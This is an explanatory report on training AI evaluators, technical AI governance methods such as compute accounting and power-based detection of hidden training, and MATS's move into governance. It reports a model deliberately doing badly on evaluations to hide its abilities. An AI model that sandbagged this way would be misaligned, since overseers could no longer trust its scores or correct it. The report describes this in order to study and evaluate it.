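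The institute also gave work to outside evaluators. Its network grew from 11 partner organisations in October 2023 to more than 20 by February 2024, and techUK (2024) lists Apollo among the partners. Without a government competing for the same people, METR and Apollo might have grown faster, but they might also have had fewer chances to test unreleased models and less reason to expect that anyone in power would read the results.

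The British institute probably enlarged the field, even if it made hiring harder for some nonprofits in the first year. The American record is worse. If a government recruits scarce experts, changes their mission and then stops publishing their work, the field can have fewer useful evaluators than before, at least until those experts find other jobs.

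## Teaching dangerous-capability evaluation

In early 2023 the usual way to learn dangerous-capability evaluation was to get a job at one of the few organisations that did it, such as ARC Evals (now METR). In her 2023 talk *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, its founder Beth Barnes explained that for each new generation of models, the team planned to work out the most plausible way it could cause a catastrophe. They would then identify the capabilities a model would need to cause it, and turn these into a concrete test or threshold. Developers could agree in advance on the safety measures to take once a model reached the threshold.

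Evaluators still follow roughly this procedure. It is easy to state, but beginners also need examples, software and someone to point out bad tests. Within about two years, a syllabus offered all three.

### The public materials

Several of the basic materials came out in the first half of 2024. Apollo Research published *A starter guide for evals* in January, METR released example tasks and advice on testing autonomous abilities in March, and the British institute released Inspect, its evaluation software, in May. Inspect mattered most for teaching because students no longer had to write their own code to connect a model to tools, record its actions and mark its answers.

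An evaluation in Inspect has three parts, as its developer JJ Allaire explains in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*. The dataset contains the test cases, each with a prompt and a target, which is either a correct answer or marking guidance. The solver is the code that controls how the model produces its answer, whether in one reply or over many steps with tools. The scorer compares the model's answer with the target. A student can change one part without changing the others.

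The institute later added a library of ready-made tests. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* describes dozens of evaluations in areas such as coding, cybersecurity and reasoning, which the institute collected with the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. Beginners can run an evaluation, read its code and try to improve it.

The 2024 guides are now mainly of historical interest, since they were written for much weaker models. Some of the arguments have lasted longer. Unit 3 of BlueDot Impact's technical course still lists *We need a Science of Evals*, an Apollo essay from January 2024, in 40 minutes of material on evaluation. Inspect is still current. One example in the AI Security Institute's guide now runs on a GPT-6 model, and in another, an agent with a command line in an isolated system has to find a hidden piece of text.

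Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, maintains *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals* for people who want a project. One of the easiest is improving an existing benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks), which takes between two days and a month. A harder one is building a test for a capability that an AI company's safety policy mentions only in general terms. Hobbhahn thinks this may be the fastest way to show an employer that one can do the work.

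### ARENA's week on evaluation

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a free bootcamp in London that teaches programmers the machine-learning skills used in AI safety. ARENA's report on its second course, held in mid-2023, lists neural networks, the inner workings of language models, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training at scale as topics, but not evaluation.

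ARENA first taught a week on evaluation in September 2024, to a cohort of 33. Chloe Li, who led the programme, and James Hindmarch designed the curriculum. They added the week because evaluation had become a crucial part of AI safety and they knew of no high-quality teaching materials on it.

*How ARENA course material gets made*, by one of ARENA's main curriculum writers, describes the method ARENA used to turn research into lessons. The writer reproduces the main results of a piece of research, preferably from existing code, and notes whatever was confusing. The writer then turns the working code into a series of exercises that each test one idea. This works well for topics such as interpretability, where students can check their results against a published finding. It is harder to apply to evaluation design, because two sensible people can write very different tests for the same danger.

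Students begin the week with threat models and test design. They learn to call a language model from their own code and build a pipeline in which one model drafts multiple-choice questions for another. They run the questions through Inspect, then write the code for agents, which gives a model tools and lets it act over many steps. By autumn 2026, ARENA had added case studies of real evaluations and optional work on AI control, which the British institute also studies. In the final week of the bootcamp, students do their own research projects.

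Students in the first version ran into bugs in the code, and the designers decided they had spent too much time on prompting models by hand and too little on agents and the software around them. The twelve people who filled in a feedback form gave the week 5.0 out of 7 for usefulness. They particularly liked the first day's conceptual work and the tests of dangerous capabilities in agents.

ARENA reported that later cohorts, in spring 2025, the following winter and summer 2026, rated their confidence in evaluation out of ten before and after the bootcamp.

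| Cohort | Applications | Participants | Confidence before | Confidence after | Estimated time to learn the week's material alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | About 350 | 33 | — | — | 1.6 weeks |
| April–May 2025 | About 350 | 28 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 1.3 weeks |
| January–February 2026 | About 370 | 29 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 1.6 weeks |
| May–June 2026 | 571 | 26 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 weeks |

The rise in confidence is large and consistent, but the last column suggests that the material is fairly easy. In summer 2026, students thought they would have needed 3.3 weeks to learn the reinforcement-learning material on their own. They finished more confident in evaluation than in any other technical subject, but only one of the 26 chose it as a favourite.

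### From a threat model to a score

A small, harmless exercise shows what an evaluator does at each stage. Before writing any questions, Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* advises, evaluators should define the decision that the results will inform, describe the risk scenarios and work out which capabilities those scenarios require. (Irregular is a company that tests AI models for security risks.)

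Suppose the decision is whether to commission an expensive expert study of how well a new model works on its own. In the threat model, someone gives an AI agent a harmful goal and leaves it running for days. To do serious damage, the agent would have to complete long chains of steps, keep track of what it had learned and recover from mistakes. A student can test part of this ability without dangerous content by measuring how often the agent completes, without help, a multi-step search through ordinary records.

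The student invents a museum and fills a folder with 300 short files, including catalogue entries, loan letters and staff lists. One question is who approved the loan of a certain painting. To answer it, the agent must find the painting's catalogue number in one file, the loan and the approving department in another, and the head of that department in a third. The museum has to be fictional because the model might have memorised a real one's catalogue.

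The student writes 40 questions, using a model to draft some of them, and then checks them with a procedure from Hobbhahn's list that is meant for existing benchmarks but also suits new ones. The student describes what makes a question good or bad and turns this into a 1-to-10 scale with an example at each level. A model rates every question. The student then reads some of the highest-rated questions, some of the lowest-rated and a random selection, and revises the scale until the ratings seem right.

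Two more checks catch problems that a rating can miss. A friend who hasn't seen the answers tries every question using the same files, which exposes ambiguous wording and gives a human score for comparison. The student also asks the model the questions without giving it the files. If it gets several right, the questions are too easy to guess.

In Inspect, the 40 questions and answers form the dataset. The solver gives the model its instructions and tools for searching and reading the files, and limits it to 30 actions per question. The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can't affect anything else. The scorer checks whether the final answer contains the right name. The student fixes bugs using five separate practice questions, because repeatedly adjusting the instructions to suit the real questions would inflate the score.

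The agent answers 14 of the 40 correctly, or 35%. With so few questions, the student needs to report a range as well. If p is the proportion correct, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives the range as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 14 out of 40, the interval runs from 22% to 50%. The calculation treats the questions as independent examples of the same kind of task. If the student had written ten questions and run each four times, the 40 results would contain less information, because attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

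Now suppose a second model answers 20 correctly. Its score is 15 percentage points higher, but a simple 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 36 points, so the two models could be equally good. Comparing them question by question might narrow the range. Otherwise the student needs more questions before concluding that one model is better.

The student should also read the transcripts. Of the first model's 26 failures, perhaps 13 happened because the model lost track of the search, 9 because it reached the 30-action limit while still making progress, and 4 because the search tool crashed on accented names. After the student repairs the tool and raises the limit to 100 actions, the same model answers 22 questions correctly. The original 35% score therefore partly reflected the faulty tool and the tight limit.

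### Why failure does not show that an ability is absent

Elicitation is evaluators' term for the effort to get a model's best performance. In the museum exercise, a better tool and a higher limit raised the score from 35% to 55%, and further changes might raise it again. A low score therefore shows only that the model failed under the test conditions. After the model's release, thousands of users will try instructions and tools that the evaluators never thought of.

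Even if the agent had failed all 40 questions, that could have been partly due to chance, and its true success rate could be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. Even a lower rate could be alarming for a dangerous task. With a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

An evaluator has to decide whether to measure possible or reliable success. If a model has a 35% chance of succeeding on each attempt at a task, it has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 4% chance of succeeding all three times. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, while a company that wants the model to run customer service should care about the lower one. In Hobbhahn's list, researchers at Princeton suggested that newcomers build more tests of reliability, because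 most evaluations measure what a system could do.

A model might also do badly on purpose. Hobbhahn lists as an open research question whether people reading a transcript can tell deliberate failure from a real lack of ability. Until evaluators can do this reliably, they cannot treat a capable model's poor score as proof that it is safe.

A genuine success is easier to interpret, since it shows that the ability exists. But finding a name in a museum's files is very different from running a harmful operation for several days, and an evaluator has to justify treating one as evidence of the other. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, covers this wider problem. When the Institute for Futures Studies announced a talk on the report's findings, it described a growing gap between what evaluations measure and what decision-makers need to know.

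### Hackathons, supervised projects and a university diploma

Apart Research, a nonprofit, runs weekend hackathons in which small teams try out a research idea and submit a short report. At a March 2024 hackathon held with METR, participants designed tasks for testing autonomous agents. A weekend is long enough to discover that an idea won't work, but leaves little time to collect human results for comparison or run a test on several models. ARENA also held a hackathon in summer 2026, and students liked having a second self-contained project in addition to their final one.

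Supervised projects give people more time to correct a bad design. At LASR Labs, a research programme in London, teams of three or four work with a supervisor to write an academic-style paper on a question drawn from a concrete threat model. The teams have to defend their choice of method to the supervisor and, if they submit the paper, to reviewers. MATS offers similar mentoring on a larger scale.

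Universities were slower to act. The *International Programme on AI Evaluations* ran online from February to April 2026, with a week in Valencia in May. It was for graduate students and people who may have to make decisions based on evaluations, including technical researchers on AI safety teams. Its 40 places were free because of funding from Open Philanthropy. According to *The world's first academic programme dedicated to AI Evaluation*, it led to an expert diploma worth 15 European credits from ValgrAI, a Valencian AI research foundation. Fifteen credits is about a quarter of a year of master's study.

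The programme had 150 scheduled hours: 90 online, 20 of practical courses and 40 in Valencia. The organisers estimated the total workload at 20 hours a week, which was more than the scheduled hours alone. The extra time allowed for subjects that a bootcamp can barely cover. Safe and Trusted AI's *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation*, a participant's account, mentions psychometrics, statistics and the study of how people use computers. Psychometrics is relevant to testing AI because psychometricians have spent a century asking whether tests of human ability measure what their designers think they do. Students also worked in small teams on an original evaluation.

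Forty people is a small number, but ARENA's four cohorts in the table total only 116. Both programmes depended on money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). ARENA pays for travel, food and accommodation but gives no stipend, so students go without five weeks' wages.

### Do short courses teach judgement?

A student can leave a short course able to build a benchmark but unable to tell whether it is worth building. Inspect makes it easy to run 1,000 questions and get a precise score, even if the questions have little to do with any realistic danger. Choosing a threat to test for takes knowledge of the relevant field, such as biology or computer security, which students cannot learn in a week of programming. They also get little experience in that week of seeing experiments go wrong.

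ARENA's students have provided some evidence for this objection. In summer 2026, some of them asked for clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. They also said the exercises gave them less immediate feedback than those in earlier weeks. These gaps are serious, because a student who compares two models on 40 questions without understanding significance may well report a difference that isn't there. The same cohort rated its confidence in designing evaluations at 8.1 out of 10, up from 5.0, though some of that confidence was probably premature.

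Coding agents make the objection more pressing. Students in that cohort asked for lessons on working with these agents, which can already write much of the routine code for an evaluation. As the code takes less work to write, more of an evaluator's value lies in choosing what to measure and noticing misleading results.

The teachers do teach threat modelling, and they start with it. They have since added the case studies, in which students can examine decisions that professional evaluators made. Hobbhahn spoke to all three of the later cohorts in the table, so students could question someone who runs an evaluation organisation. Several students who criticised the week in 2026 also said ARENA should keep it.

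ARENA also presents itself as one stage in a person's training. It lists MATS, LASR and Pivotal among the places its alumni go next, and says it aims to give people the skills, community and confidence to contribute to technical safety work. This is a good answer to the critics for students who continue to a supervised project, and a fair one for those who join a team with experts in the relevant danger. A biologist can supply the threat model while a recent graduate builds the agent and runs the test. A graduate who starts designing evaluations alone is more likely to make the mistakes the critics predict.

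Data on graduates' careers are encouraging but hard to interpret. ARENA names Apollo, METR and the British institute among its alumni's employers. Six of the 26 people in the summer 2026 cohort had full-time safety jobs lined up when they finished, but all six had received their offers before the bootcamp began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of attending. Most of the eight people with offers in spring 2025 also had them before they arrived. Many of those eight came to learn how to do their new jobs better, so ARENA may have improved their work without getting them hired.

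LASR reports that 90% of its past participants went on to work in AI safety or security, including at the British institute, Apollo, and OpenAI's dangerous-capability evaluations team. Leading machine-learning conferences accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. Peer review is a better check on experimental design than a student's own rating, but reviewers do not usually judge whether a threat model is realistic. LASR's papers also cover topics other than evaluation.

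Neither programme has shown that its graduates design better evaluations than similar people who learned on the job. ARENA could get some of this evidence with little effort by asking students to design a test at the start and end of the week, then having experienced evaluators grade the designs without knowing which came first.

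## Technical AI governance as a new hybrid track

Evaluation is one part of technical AI governance, the technical work that makes it possible to write, apply and enforce rules for AI. The field also includes less familiar work, such as using a data centre's electricity consumption to tell whether the centre is training a model. By 2025 at least one fellowship had given the field its own track, between technical safety research and policy.

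### What the field covers

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defined the field as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". It excluded work that directly makes AI systems safer, so a new way of training models to be honest would not count, but a way for a regulator to check a company's claims about its model would. The paper has 33 authors, including Garfinkel and Anderljung of GovAI and Nitarshan Rajkumar, the first researcher in Britain's AI taskforce.

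| Task | Example of an open problem | Useful backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing models | Measuring how much a set of tests has missed | Machine learning |
| Controlling access | Letting an outside auditor study a model closely without being able to copy it | Machine learning, cryptography |
| Verifying claims | Proving that the public is using the same version of a model that an auditor tested | Machine learning, cryptography |
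| Securing systems | Enclosing a chip so that tampering leaves a trace, without interfering with its cooling | Hardware engineering |
| Tracking computing power | Telling whether chips are training a model while protecting the customer's privacy | Machine learning, cryptography, hardware engineering |

Assessment and verification are easy to confuse. Finding out what data a company used to train its model is assessment, while checking the company's claim that it used a particular dataset is verification. The paper also includes two broader tasks, turning legal requirements into technical ones and monitoring the AI industry. Reuel and colleagues warned that some of these tools could do harm. For example, hardware that reports on large training runs could help a government spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate work.

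### Laws that assumed missing technology

Before the list of open problems was published, *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the methods available to researchers. It found that many of the rules depended on methods that did not exist or were unreliable.

The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but nobody could check whether a developer was secretly training such a model. The Act also requires developers to evaluate these models with standard methods, but for many risks no evaluations existed. Chinese rules required recommendation services to stop the spread of "negative information", although researchers could not make a model follow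 chosen values consistently.

Some of these gaps are only partly technical. The AI Act requires training data with suitable statistical properties to limit bias, but the paper points out that no agreed definition of fairness exists to measure the data against. An engineer can measure several kinds of fairness, but someone else has to decide which one the law should protect.

The paper's other premise is that governments lack people who understand the technology. The paper cites American figures showing that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government and over 65% went to companies, but these come from a 2017 source and predate the hiring described earlier. Its example of the Boeing 737 crashes supports the premise better. American aviation regulators did not fully understand the flight-control software involved and wrongly classified it as low-risk, so they did not examine it more closely.

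The paper suggested that individual researchers advise governments part-time, join the bodies that write technical standards, start auditing organisations, or enter government through TechCongress or Horizon. It also called for interdisciplinary research funding, smaller pay gaps, legal protection for auditors and more policy fellowships. Most of these proposals would move existing experts closer to government but do less for recent graduates who still need to learn the technical work.

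### How an inspector could check a training limit

Suppose several countries agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. An inspector has to check what a data centre's 20,000 AI chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, did over the past 180 days. The operator says that all the chips spent 60 days training a permitted model and 120 days running finished models for customers (inference).

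*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for the total:

operations = peak speed of a chip × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. At 40% utilisation, the declared training run used about 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the limit. But if the chips had really spent all 180 days on one run, that run would have used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, exceeding the limit in the agreement.

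At this speed the chips would need 145 days to reach the limit, so the inspector only has to confirm that they spent at least 36 days on something else, rather than account for every hour. Scher and Thiergart describe this approach, called compute accounting, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which they wrote for the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley.

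The answer depends heavily on utilisation. If the operator's engineers had secretly reached 50%, the chips could hit the limit in 116 days, and the inspector would need to account for 65 days instead of 36. A careful inspector would therefore assume the highest plausible utilisation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, lists estimating this maximum for a given data centre among its research problems.

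Counting the chips is the easy part. Inspectors can check each chip's identifier and install cameras to make sure nobody adds or removes any. Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors could be ready to do the count within a year.

The operator's logs and bills show what the chips were supposedly doing, but the operator could falsify them. To test the declared training run, the inspector could ask for saved copies of the model from different points in training, along with the code and data. Computers that both sides trust would then repeat part of the run and compare the results. Training involves some randomness, so the results may not match exactly even if the operator is honest. The operator would also have to let these computers handle its code, which could be among a government's most closely guarded secrets.

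Some chips have security features that let two parties run an agreed test without seeing each other's data. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, but they expect that attackers could break the current versions of these features.

### Looking for hidden training

Power measurements can help the inspector check the 120 days of supposed inference. Unlike inference, training a model across thousands of chips makes power use rise and fall in a regular cycle. The chips use more power while they compute and less while they exchange results, and they repeat this about once a second.

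Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data centre's power supply. When the operator did not try to hide training runs, their method detected at least 96% of them from five minutes of readings. It gave a false alarm in 1% of the five-minute periods without a large training run. A day has 288 such periods, so a data centre with no large training run would set off about three false alarms daily. They therefore also tested a method that combines a whole day's evidence, and it raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

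Operators can try to disguise the rhythm. With the best strategy that Kimpson and colleagues found, 13% of runs escaped detection for a full day. But in a test on a very small language model, this strategy required 93% more computing to get the same result. If the same increase applied in the example, a disguised run would take about 280 days to match an ordinary 145-day run, which would give the inspector much longer to notice it.

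Other researchers have taken measurements closer to the chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports distinguishing training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using five-second recordings from a sensor clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98.2% accuracy in telling training from other work on nine types of chip, using readings that the chips already produce. However, the operator's software passes on these readings and could fake them.

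Progress has been fast: *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) described resistance to deliberate evasion as undemonstrated, and all three teams have now tested it. But none has tested a method on a real data centre full of chips training together. A power meter also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so some innocent work could trigger it, and an inspector who relied on that evidence alone might wrongly accuse a rival country.

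The operator could also split the training among several cloud providers, which makes it harder to detect, or use a data centre that the inspector doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues therefore propose several independent kinds of evidence, including security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, interviews with staff, whistleblowers and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes need little new technology, so countries could start them soonest, but their value depends on whether people who know about a violation will report it.

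Even a perfect inspection would show only that the data centre stayed within the limit. Scher and Thiergart say that the size of a training run is unlikely to remain a good enough proxy for danger. Better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation, and further training can make an existing model more dangerous.

### Where people learn the work

MIRI spent years on technical alignment research before shifting towards communication and governance in summer 2023, according to its job advertisement *Technical Governance Researcher*. Its technical governance fellowship was partly a way to recruit. *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) offered fellows $1,200 a week for eight weeks of mostly remote work. They would spend the first week in Berkeley choosing or designing a project, then work on it with guidance from MIRI's team.

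The suggested projects included detecting training on monitored chips, studying the US president's legal power to intervene in AI development, and planning for incidents that might change public opinion. Some projects assumed an international agreement to halt AI progress. A halt would be much more drastic than a reporting threshold, but inspectors could use many of the same methods for both.

MIRI ran the fellowship in summer 2026 and had no plans afterwards to repeat it soon. It published its reading lists and advised newcomers to spend a few dozen hours on them after an introductory course. In its experience, promising researchers had usually learned a lot about the field before they joined a fellowship.

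ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, England, has a separate technical governance track. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists nine people in that track, nine in technical safety and twelve in governance. The technical governance fellows included a semiconductor engineer who had worked on technology strategy at NATO, a lawyer with an engineering degree, a former head of data analytics at Meta and an MIT undergraduate. ERA is keeping all three tracks for its ten-week winter fellowship in 2027.

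MATS includes technical AI governance in its policy and governance track, with streams (small groups with their own mentors) on data centre inspections and on verification, the latter with Mauricio Baker of the RAND paper. It has accepted people with backgrounds in law, economics and history as well as computer science. For autumn 2026, it encouraged applications from policy professionals who could engage with AI systems technically, especially those who knew about national security, cybersecurity or nuclear policy. Fellowships are already contributing to the research. Kimpson and Graham list MATS as an affiliation on their power-meter study, and Gargiulo did his work at Pivotal.

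Researchers also meet at workshops, including those on technical AI governance that ICML hosted in Vancouver in 2025 and in Seoul in 2026, where Rahman and Tajdari presented their results. These workshops help people who already have results to share, but they don't replace teaching. The Valencian diploma teaches evaluation at university level, but evaluation is only one part of the field.

Much less information is available about the jobs people take afterwards. ERA's profiles describe fellows' earlier careers but not the jobs they took next. Lennart Heim's path from GovAI fellow to head of a technical governance team at RAND is encouraging, but he became a fellow before the 2024 papers defined the field.

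### A distinct skill or a new label

Much of the field consists of older specialties under a new name. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* sorts its problems by researchers' existing backgrounds, such as cryptography or statistics, and says many of its security topics could also count as AI safety. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed their detection method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves.

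ERA's projects show how loosely people use the label "technical governance". One fellow in that track studied the governance of AI chips, another tested models for their usefulness in influence operations, and a third built a benchmark for breaches of American housing law. A former employee of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who studied how its inspection tools might apply to AI, was in the ordinary governance track. An employer who sees "technical governance" on a CV should probably ask what the project was.

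It is harder to show that people adopted the label "technical AI governance" to attract funding. Reuel and colleagues wrote partly for research funders, and Baker and colleagues asked for money from philanthropists and government agencies. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a 2025 report on hardware for enforcing rules on AI chips, but it may have wanted the hardware regardless of the field's name.

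Verification is the best candidate for a distinct skill. An engineer who monitors a data centre for its owner can usually trust the readings, but an inspector has to assume that the owner may be cheating, while still protecting the owner's secrets and explaining to diplomats how often an alarm will be wrong. People can learn each of these skills in an existing profession, but few jobs would teach them all.

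Few people seem able to supervise newcomers. Baker worked on the list of open problems, the RAND paper and the power-meter study, and also mentored at MATS. Kulp helped write the RAND paper and the study of a single chip. Rahman co-wrote the study of chip readings and mentored for SPAR, a part-time research programme that listed his project on international cooperation under MIRI's team.

A scarcity of mentors doesn't prove a shortage of workers, though, since a field with few jobs would also have few mentors. Governments have had trouble hiring technical experts in general, but nobody yet works as an inspector of training runs under an international agreement. Export controls could create jobs sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud providers report each customer's computing use twice a year to the US Commerce Department or to accredited auditors.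 Either would need staff who can check the figures. Until something like this happens, specializing in verification is less risky for a chip engineer, who can return to industry, than for a policy graduate who has learned little else.

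## MATS: from an alignment programme to one with governance tracks

MATS is a ten- to twelve-week mentoring programme, mostly in Berkeley. It began in the winter of 2021–22 with technical alignment research. Its initials originally stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. Unlike GovAI and Horizon, which worked on policy from the start, MATS had to decide how much of an established technical programme to give to governance.

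### The plan to change the mix of research

In winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 63 of its 429 applicants. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 52% of the cohort's presentations featured interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the calculations a model performs.

MATS had about 60 scholars when roughly 500 people did technical safety research, so it could change what the field worked on without meaning to. It planned to choose fewer mentors in mechanistic interpretability and more in evaluations, control and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work is hard to check).

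MATS also planned to add governance mentors. Rocket and colleagues saw a "growing consensus" that policy could help reduce existential risks from AI, and thought the field needed more programmes in which experienced people supervised research. MATS already had the staff and offices to run one. Rocket and colleagues thought technical governance suited MATS especially well, but that MATS could also host traditional policy research and complement the existing governance fellowships.

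Rocket and colleagues argued that governance could reduce a risk MATS already worried about, and that too few programmes trained people for governance work. MATS would start cautiously, with at least two technical governance mentors in summer 2024, and the results would influence whether it continued the governance mentoring.

Funding may also have affected the choice of subjects. That winter MATS could not afford all the scholars its mentors wanted, and its budget depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about the mentors. But Rocket and colleagues do not report that any funder asked for governance research.

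### The search for governance mentors

MATS had wanted governance mentors for more than a year. In the discussion below Rocket and colleagues' retrospective, co-director Ryan Kidd wrote that MATS had supported Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo in winter 2022–23, but neither took scholars beyond the training stage. MATS had little success with the next two cohorts either. It then contacted 25 researchers in AI governance, policy and national security about the following two programmes, and seven more people expressed interest. By the time of the discussion, it had four governance mentors for summer 2024.

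Kidd thought that GovAI, IAPS, Horizon, ERA and similar programmes were already making good use of the available people. He also suspected that some governance researchers did not want to associate with MATS, which had "alignment" in its name and close ties to Berkeley's rationalist community, a movement devoted to clear reasoning, many of whose members worry about AI.

Akash, a commenter who worked in AI policy, suggested that MATS was changing too slowly. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had ranked highest in a survey of the cohort's career interests. Akash argued that MATS had helped produce these preferences through its choice of mentors and scholars, and pointed out that ERA was devoting two-thirds of its places to governance and technical governance. Kidd replied that MATS was considering a bigger shift but could not find enough mentors.

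His explanation is convincing for 2024, given how many people MATS had approached, but it is harder to assess for later cohorts. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports applications from 115 prospective mentors, about twice the 57 who took part. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that the programme accepted only 27% of prospective mentors for winter 2026. Neither figure separates governance mentors from technical ones, so MATS may have been turning away technical mentors while still looking for people in policy.

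### Governance gets its own tracks

MATS had 60 scholars and 15 mentors in summer 2023, according to *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*. It has since roughly doubled in size, with the number of mentors growing much faster than the number of scholars, whom MATS now calls fellows.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Place of governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | One governance or strategy mentor with trainees |
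| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 or 23 (the retrospective gives both) | Almost entirely technical research |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 | 40 | At least four governance mentors |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | Governance and Strategy |
| Summer 2026 | 120 planned | 100 planned | Policy and Strategy, Technical Governance, Compute Infrastructure |

Kokotajlo eventually returned, and MATS's *AI Governance & Strategy* lists him as a mentor with Eli Lifland, his colleague at the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed forecasts of how AI might develop.

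By summer 2025 governance had a clear but small place in the programme. MATS (2025) sorted the cohort's posters by track, with 8 in Governance and Strategy, 11 in Interpretability, 14 in Evaluations and 21 in Oversight and Control. Interpretability had fallen from about half of the presentations to no more than a sixth of the posters. The categories had changed, so the comparison is rough, but MATS had clearly carried out its plan to reduce interpretability. Other technical subjects gained far more from this than governance did.

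The governance posters covered a wide range of work. Pranav Mehta looked for lessons in the financial regulation that followed the 2008 crisis. Brendan Halstead built a forecasting model to estimate how long countries negotiating a pause in AI development could be confident it would last. Naci Cankaya proposed a way to use one or two Nvidia servers to verify the computations of an entire data centre while protecting the operator's privacy.

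MATS also applied its labels loosely. Cankaya's mentor, Mauricio Baker, supervised Daniel Reuter's project on how AI companies could prove that they comply with laws and treaties, but MATS put Reuter's talk under Security. Winnie Xiao's test of whether AI agents could profit by exploiting flaws in blockchain contracts was also under Security, although it measured a dangerous capability.

### Who applied in summer 2026

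For summer 2026, MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time. Mentors had previously done most of the reviewing for their own streams. Under the new process, applicants chose one or more tracks in the first stage, and MATS scored their materials in the second. Those who reached the third stage applied to particular streams, whose mentors ranked the applicants they wanted.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants and 126 offers. The offer rates below are calculated from its figures.

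| Track chosen | Applicants | Reached third stage | Offers | Offer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 157 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and Strategy | 445 | 201 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 6 | 2.2% |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 804 | 126 | 5.7% |

On these figures, people who chose Policy and Strategy were more likely than those who chose Empirical to reach the third stage (45% against 38%), but about half as likely to get an offer once there (8% against 17%). Offers also depend on how many places the mentors had, and governance had far fewer mentors, so the lower offer rate does not show that Policy and Strategy candidates were weaker.

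The track figures add up to 186 offers, 60 more than MATS made, because many people chose several tracks. Someone who chose both Empirical and Technical Governance counts under both, even if an interpretability mentor made the offer. The sum of the 17, 20 and 6 offers in the policy, governance and compute rows is therefore not the number of people who went on to do governance research.

MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* counts 584 distinct people who chose Policy and Strategy, Technical Governance or both, which is 27% of all applicants. The two tracks' applicant counts add up to 818, so 234 people must have chosen both.

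Mentors ranked 39 of the 584 applicants. The two tracks had 30 and 25 ranked applicants, so 16 of those ranked had chosen both. Only ranked applicants got offers, so at most 16 people can appear in both tracks' offer counts. Between 21 and 37 of the 584 therefore got offers, or 3.6% to 6.3%. The rate could be slightly above the programme's average or well below it.

Most successful applicants had some interest in technical research. Of the 126 offers, 107 went to people who had chosen Empirical. At most 19 went to governance applicants who had not, and possibly fewer, because some of the 19 may have chosen only Theory or Compute Infrastructure. MATS attracted many people who were curious about governance but gave few places to those who wanted only governance.

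MATS has become much harder to get into. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, about 15% in winter 2023–24 and 4.3% in summer 2025. The offer rate for summer 2026 is 5.7%, slightly higher than the year before, even though MATS had added tracks that could attract new kinds of applicants.

### How far to trust the figures

The summer 2026 figures come from an unsigned set of 31 analyses of internal data, dated 10 May 2026 (MATS, 2026). The methodology notes in MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* mention a file called CLAUDE.md, the name Anthropic's coding agent uses for its instruction file, so an AI system probably did some of the work.

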